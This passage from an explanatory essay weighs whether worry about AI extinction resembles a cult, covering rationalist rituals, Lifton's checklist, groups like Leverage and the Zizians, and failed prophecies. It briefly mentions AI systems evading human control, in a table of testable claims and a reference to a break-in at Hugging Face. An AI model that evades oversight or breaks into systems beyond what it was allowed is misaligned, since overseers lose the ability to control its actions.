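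This fits hope about AI better than fear of it, but the same person often has both. Samuel reports in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence. He still told her that superintelligence is humanity's only hope of ever colonizing the galaxies.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the hope and the fear to the same set of overlapping movements. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for these movements, which are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities, and longtermists put great moral weight on the far future. In a paper presented on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR,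 they argue that these movements' ideas drive the race to build AGI and that the values behind them go back to the eugenics movement.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. People can't infer much about someone's p(doom) from it, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI companies to stop, and many of the people running those companies. Shared intellectual roots might explain why both talk so readily about the fate of galaxies. But a belief with disreputable origins can still be true, just as chemistry is sound despite owing a good deal to alchemists.

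Some rationalists have also created something close to a religious service. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a hostile essay about the movement, Duncan describes a Secular Solstice held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly 500 people came, including employees of organizations trying to build AI or contain it. Raymond Arnold, who has described his role as a "village priest", started the tradition in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. In Berkeley, a choir of 28 sang and the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point, Arnold's voice broke as he told the room that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%.

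A ceremony like this could make a belief firmer, because it is presumably harder to change your mind about something you have mourned with your friends. But the ceremony isn't evidence for or against the danger of AI, just as candlelit vigils about nuclear weapons aren't evidence about whether those weapons work.

### How much the resemblance should count

If AI really were likely to kill everyone, the first people to notice would probably talk about the end of the world, feel that they knew something others didn't, and beg everyone to act before it was too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of warnings about real dangers would sound like this, as would 90% of warnings about imaginary ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, so the resemblance to a cult should lower a 10% credence that the danger is real only to about 9%.

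The poor record of doomsday predictions is a better objection. Every prediction that humanity would be extinct by now has been wrong, but this is the only record anyone could observe, because nobody would be left to record a success. A more useful test is whether the people making a prediction use a method that gets smaller things right. Climate science has a record of doing so, unlike reading dates out of scripture. Researchers checked 17 early projections of global warming and found that all of them got the direction right and ten closely matched the warming that followed.

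Judged this way, people worried about AI have a mixed record. AI researchers overpromised for decades. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported that most people in the field were disappointed with its first 25 years, and Japan spent $850 million on a Fifth Generation computer project that had achieved little when it ended in 1992. More recently, AI has improved faster than forecasters expected. The experts in the 2022 tournament were more worried than the superforecasters and less surprised by how fast AI improved. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether people can control AI.

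A technology can also pose real dangers even when people hold foolish beliefs about it. Doctors once prescribed radium as a medicine, and enthusiasts later expected to put nuclear reactors in cars, but these beliefs were not evidence about whether an atomic bomb would explode.

Zack Davis, a longtime rationalist, argued that the religious comparison explains very little in emails he exchanged with Cade Metz of The New York Times, who was writing a book about the movement, and later published (Davis, 2025). Davis admitted that he had made the comparison himself in his diary at 17. But he asked why Yudkowsky had so much more influence on the people who build AI than Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer whose predictions of a technological paradise fit the idea of a techno-religion much better. He answered that technical readers found Yudkowsky's philosophy credible. This is a guess, and credible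 philosophy can be wrong, but people who mainly wanted a substitute for heaven would have had more reason to follow Kurzweil.

### Which claims could anyone test?

Andreessen's more serious complaint is that the case for concern is "non-scientific" because its supporters can't say what would falsify it. *Are you feeling it?*, an October 2025 MIT Technology Review article by Will Douglas Heaven, makes a related argument about AGI in general, comparing it to a conspiracy theory. Heaven thinks both have a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a hidden truth for believers to uncover, and a hope of salvation. He grants that AI's results can be jaw-dropping and that the comparison isn't exact. A conspiracy theory usually involves a secret plot, while AI companies announce their plans to investors.

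Heaven's example of flexibility is the reaction to GPT-5, which disappointed many people in the summer of 2025. Believers moved back their dates for AGI rather than concluding that it was impossible. Heaven also quotes Jeremy Cohen, a researcher who once studied People Unlimited, a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others decided they must have done something wrong.

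No death could refute that belief, because the members had an excuse for each one. A careful forecaster, by contrast, should move a forecast back after slow progress. That becomes an excuse if someone keeps moving the date but never becomes less sure that AGI is coming. The example is also weaker now, because within about a year AI had solved a mathematical problem that researchers had not expected it to solve until the 2050s. People were therefore right to keep expecting rapid progress after GPT-5.

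Some claims about AI risk are much easier to test than others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will outdo experts at nearly all work by a stated year | The year passes and it hasn't |
| More capable AI systems will evade human control more often | Better systems do so less often, in tests they can't recognize as tests |
| No known method could align a superintelligence | A method keeps working as systems overtake their supervisors |
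| A superintelligence would kill everyone | Someone builds one and people survive |
| AI will kill everyone some day | Nothing, since there is always more time |

Andreessen's criticism is fair when applied to the last claim, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The claim is testable in principle, but the test might leave nobody alive to learn the result. That makes it a bad experiment to run, but the claim is still meaningful. People who hold it can say which of the easier-to-test claims it depends on, and change their confidence in it when those turn out to be true or false.

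Andreessen's own position has the same weakness. He writes that AI has no goals and will not come alive any more than a toaster will, and that people own and control it. If this is a prediction about what AI systems do, the break-in at Hugging Face counts against it. If he means that AI has no inner desires, nothing it does could prove him wrong, but an AI that behaves as if it had desires could still be dangerous. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he describes its benefits but treats it as mere code when he describes its risks.

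Jacobs also objects to Andreessen's evidence that fear of AI is another moral panic. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, which collects old scares about things like electric lighting and the radio. Jacobs objects that the archive leaves out people who correctly predicted harm. A collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false. Andreessen concedes that a moral panic may start from a legitimate concern.

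### Groups that did go wrong

Psychologists and former members have written several checklists for judging whether a group is a cult. One of the best known comes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people subjected to "thought reform" in Communist China. In a 1961 book, he described eight features of the environment that had influenced them.

| Feature | What the group does |
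|---|---|
| Milieu control | Limits what members hear and whom they talk to |
| Mystical manipulation | Stages events that seem spontaneous and credits them to a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | Divides the world into good and evil and shames members who fall short |
| Cult of confession | Gets members to reveal private faults and uses them as a means of control |
| Sacred science | Treats its doctrine as beyond question |
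| Loading the language | Uses stock phrases that put an end to thought |
| Doctrine over person | Overrules members' own experience when it conflicts with the doctrine |
| Dispensing of existence | Decides whose life has value |

Lifton didn't set a threshold at which a group counts as practicing thought reform. Almost any committed group shows some of these features to a small degree, and the more strongly a group shows them, the closer its practices are to thought reform.

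Several groups of rationalists strongly showed the features of a cult. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups did no real harm. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people connected with such groups. They included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties gave Brennan unusual access, but also a reason to be kind to the wider community.

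Leverage Research tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its staff diagrammed one another's beliefs and goals, and practiced "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Someone who reported while irritated that they did not love their partner might end the relationship as a result. Some groups within Leverage held "debugging" sessions that lasted six hours or more. A trainer who broke people down in these sessions might be unable to sleep because her own debugging had given her panic attacks.

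Researchers lived together, mostly dated each other, and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and mail. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't keep the others in check. Staff began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that might pass from one person to another, and over time many came to believe the occult could really manipulate the subconscious. Leverage eventually broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. These practices match at least confession, milieu control and doctrine over person on Lifton's list. But there was no single leader to blame, according to Brennan's interviewees, and some research groups stayed fairly normal to the end.

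The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after a blogger called Ziz, were far more dangerous. Brennan links them to six violent deaths. Leslie, who writes a newsletter called The Ruffian, mentions a gun battle in Vermont that killed a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian, and the shooting of another member's parents in Pennsylvania. Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, according to which they should always escalate when threatened. Brennan found no former members to interview, so this explanation is partly speculation. But the man accused of murdering the main witness against several Zizians seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If so, nobody could have controlled him by isolating him or depriving him of sleep.

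### What made them go wrong

Beliefs about psychology and decision theory did the immediate damage in these groups. None of them fell apart over the claim that AI might kill everyone, but in Brennan's account, fear about AI still contributed by raising the stakes of everything else. Someone who expects extinction but lacks the skills for a job in AI safety may join any project that seems to help, or spend years trying to repair their own mind to become useful. People at Leverage and among the Zizians felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived, and their ordinary quarrels came to seem just as important.

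Many who joined were also poor, ill or cut off from their families, so they had few places to go if they left. Others came to the movement hoping that a trustworthy authority would remake them. Brennan thinks the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think better, encouraged this hope by implicitly promising that readers could solve all their problems and join a small elite shaping the future.

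But things did not always end badly for vulnerable, idealistic people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the "lightcone", meaning the whole future of the reachable universe, depended on his learning to program. He learned, recovered, and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan found that groups stayed healthy when they had outside tasks they could clearly fail at, such as writing software, and went wrong when members spent their days in tense conversations about each other's psychology.

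Several of Brennan's interviewees thought that taking ideas too seriously was itself dangerous. Brennan advises readers to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is fine or that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration would probably agree with most of that advice. Applied to AI, it is a reason to be less confident in the argument that AI could cause extinction and to be very wary of anyone who uses that argument to excuse harm, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

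The groups were small, and Leslie writes that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians. But the community's disapproval sometimes made things worse. Members of Leverage had to defend or apologize for their employer whenever they went to parties, so they went less often and lost touch with people who might have told them that something was wrong. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting. Checking this would require knowing how many rationalists there are and how many such groups form in similar circles, like the Bay Area's spiritual and self-improvement movements.

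### Is the wider field like this?

According to MIT Technology Review, Peter Thiel told Sam Altman in late 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company". This accusation covers the most people, because it would explain the beliefs of those who have had no contact with a group like Leverage.

In a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, Yudkowsky warned his readers that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, will drift toward becoming a cult unless its members constantly resist. He compared this to cooling a house in hot weather, which works only while the air conditioner is running. The essay is little evidence by itself that his readers avoided the drift, since a group could admire the warning and drift anyway.

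Isolation is the item on Lifton's list that the field comes closest to meeting. Transformer has reported that many safety researchers in the Bay Area live, work and date within the same small circle. Someone there who stops believing in the cause may also lose friends, a home and a career. Shapiro says people ganged up on him before he left. But nobody stops these researchers from reading critics, and many of them reply to critics as part of their job. The Singularity Institute's staff publicly answered Karnofsky's 2012 critique, and he later became one of the field's most important funders. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from efforts to organize the community, discourages isolation, and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

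Guilt and moral urgency are common too. Brennan asks rationalists not to act as though people's lives are pointless if they can't work in AI safety, which suggests that some do. This is harmful, but doctors and aid workers can also make each other feel guilty, and Lifton's "demand for purity" involves a group that exploits the guilt.

The field's jargon is less cult-like than it looks. Lifton was worried about phrases that end a discussion, whereas "P(doom)" usually starts one, because people who use it have to give a number that others can attack. Words like "lightcone" may make newcomers feel that they have joined something, but so does the vocabulary of any hobby. "Doomer" and "cult" are arguably better examples of what Lifton meant, since people often use them to avoid answering an argument.

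Treating doctrine as beyond question would be more serious, but the evidence is mostly against this accusation. Concerned people publish widely different probabilities and take part in forecasting tournaments that score their predictions, and over half of those in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates. Insiders also dispute the field's central claims. Davis mentions Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects language models to plateau before a different kind of AI overtakes them. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2019 that people had an incentive to invent reasons for thinking AGI was near. Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute, told Metz that Yudkowsky's reputation had grown much faster than his record of correct predictions.

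These dissenters mostly dispute how soon the danger will come, or who deserves credit for seeing it. Fewer people inside the field argue that the danger is negligible, probably because people who think so are less likely to work in the field, rather than because anyone enforces agreement.

The remaining features on Lifton's list fit poorly. People find the Solstice moving, but the organizers announce the program beforehand and nobody claims it is a miracle. Researchers who admit mistakes usually admit to wrong forecasts rather than private sins. Andreessen objects that worried people call for violence, by which he means Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centers. It is reasonable to find this alarming, and someone who reasons badly about extreme stakes can use them to justify almost anything. But Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a ban that would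 protect everybody, including people who disagree with him. People who believe in AI doom also expect to die along with everyone else, unlike followers of most apocalyptic religions, who expect to be saved.

Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, has a good explanation of why people keep using the word "cult". He guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults, such as unusual shared beliefs and a charismatic leader, and call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of them. They don't always distinguish that group from one that has all of them. The Berkeley rationalists have several of the traits but not the most harmful ones.

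Even if they had them all, they could not account for most of the people who are worried. More than a third of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after decades in university departments. Most of the Americans who tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity have surely never heard of the Sequences, and many of them hold the view loosely, while a cult would want them to hold it firmly.

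### Believers in the machine

Some people who welcome AGI fit the same checklist at least as well. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project's website calls the manifesto that Andreessen published in October 2023 more of a "religious catechism", because it consists mostly of sentences that begin "We believe". Accelerationism is among the beliefs it lists, and its language about murder is closer to Lifton's demand for purity than most writing about AI risk is. The investor Masayoshi Son told SoftBank's investors in 2023 that people and AI together would create a new kind of "superhuman", according to Fortune (2023).

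The laboratories had rituals too. In a 2023 Atlantic article quoted by Gravestein, three OpenAI employees said that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He often repeated the phrase "feel the AGI" and reportedly led staff in chanting it. Sutskever is hard to place in either camp, because he also found the technology terrifying and left in 2024 to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence.

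In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein compares the whole industry to a religion, with digital gods and threats of damnation. He trained as humanist clergy, so he may be quicker than most people to see religious parallels. But religious-sounding promises are easy to find in the industry. Demis Hassabis has said that AGI could begin an era in which people "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky hopes for if anyone solves alignment.

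Accelerationists are mostly a scattered group who agree with each other online, so the group has little control over what its members hear. AI companies have more power over their staff. They keep research secret, tell employees that they are making history, and pay them partly in shares that they lose if they leave too early, as Jacob Coxon did. But commercial secrecy and a grand mission are normal in technology companies, and Coxon's former colleagues could agree with him in public and keep their jobs. Anyone who excuses this as ordinary corporate life should also excuse shared houses and jargon as ordinary life in a subculture. None of this shows that the optimists are wrong about AI, for the same reasons that the Solstice doesn't show that the pessimists are wrong.

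### When a prophecy fails

Critics often predict that people worried about AI extinction will believe in it even more strongly when the world fails to end. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. She said flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

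No saucers came. Early the next morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers kept their faith and eagerly sought the publicity they had once shunned. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. A believer who has given up a job for a prophecy can ease that discomfort by winning converts, since a belief feels truer when more people share it.

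Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. It had sent out press releases and published letters in magazines. The researchers' notes describe followers "pounding" five teenage visitors to accept that they were among the 144,000 who would be saved.

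The researchers also interfered with the group. Riecken let members treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, he walked out, apparently in doubt, then came back and declared that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and wrote the famous message. Another observer faked messages from aliens. By one count, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

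The group dissolved soon afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Other researchers who looked for the same effect generally didn't find it. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, recruited less after failed predictions. Kelly also points out that groups that survive a failure are the easiest to study, so the literature makes survival look more common than it is.

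The historian Aaron Gulyas is less sure that the old account has been discredited. He told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after 1954, and that a flawed study does little to undermine the idea of dissonance. The facts he and Kelly cite are compatible, because Martin stopped believing in the flood but still believed in the aliens. Whether her belief survived depends on which belief one means, and the same question will arise about AI.

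Yudkowsky used Festinger's story in another essay from 2007 to suggest that a failed prophecy can make a group more extreme without making any member more extreme. Suppose 60 of 100 people put the chance of doom at 20% and the other 40 put it at 90%, for an average of 48%. If a failed forecast persuades half of the moderates to leave, the average among the remaining 70 people rises to 60%. This arithmetic holds even though Kelly's findings mean that Festinger's story no longer works as an example of it.

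AI forecasters may soon face a similar test. Three of the people behind AI 2027 have already moved their median dates for very powerful AI into the 2030s. A missed date should count against their view of the danger, but less heavily than the saucers' failure to arrive counted against Martin's belief in the aliens, because the aliens were her only source for the date.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, a 40% chance that it comes later, and a 10% chance that it never comes. They also see a 30% risk of catastrophe if it comes, so their p(doom) is 0.9 × 30%, or 27%. If 2027 ends without it, the chance that it ever comes falls from 90% to 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%, and their p(doom) should fall to 24%. They would be overreacting if they stopped worrying entirely, but leaving their estimate at 27% would be the mistake that critics expect. Skeptics who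 are sure that AI will stall face a similar test whenever it keeps advancing.

People may not decide whom to trust by this arithmetic. One commenter on Davis's emails warned that the movement could lose a lot of credibility for crying wolf, and would deserve to, if language models don't lead to superintelligence, even though the real danger might be only five or fifteen years further off. Someone replied that they wished a prominent person would say now that superintelligence is probably a long way away and would still kill everyone, so that people might have somebody left to believe. But the person replying wasn't sure that a failed forecast would damage anyone's credibility much, since it doesn't seem to in many other debates.
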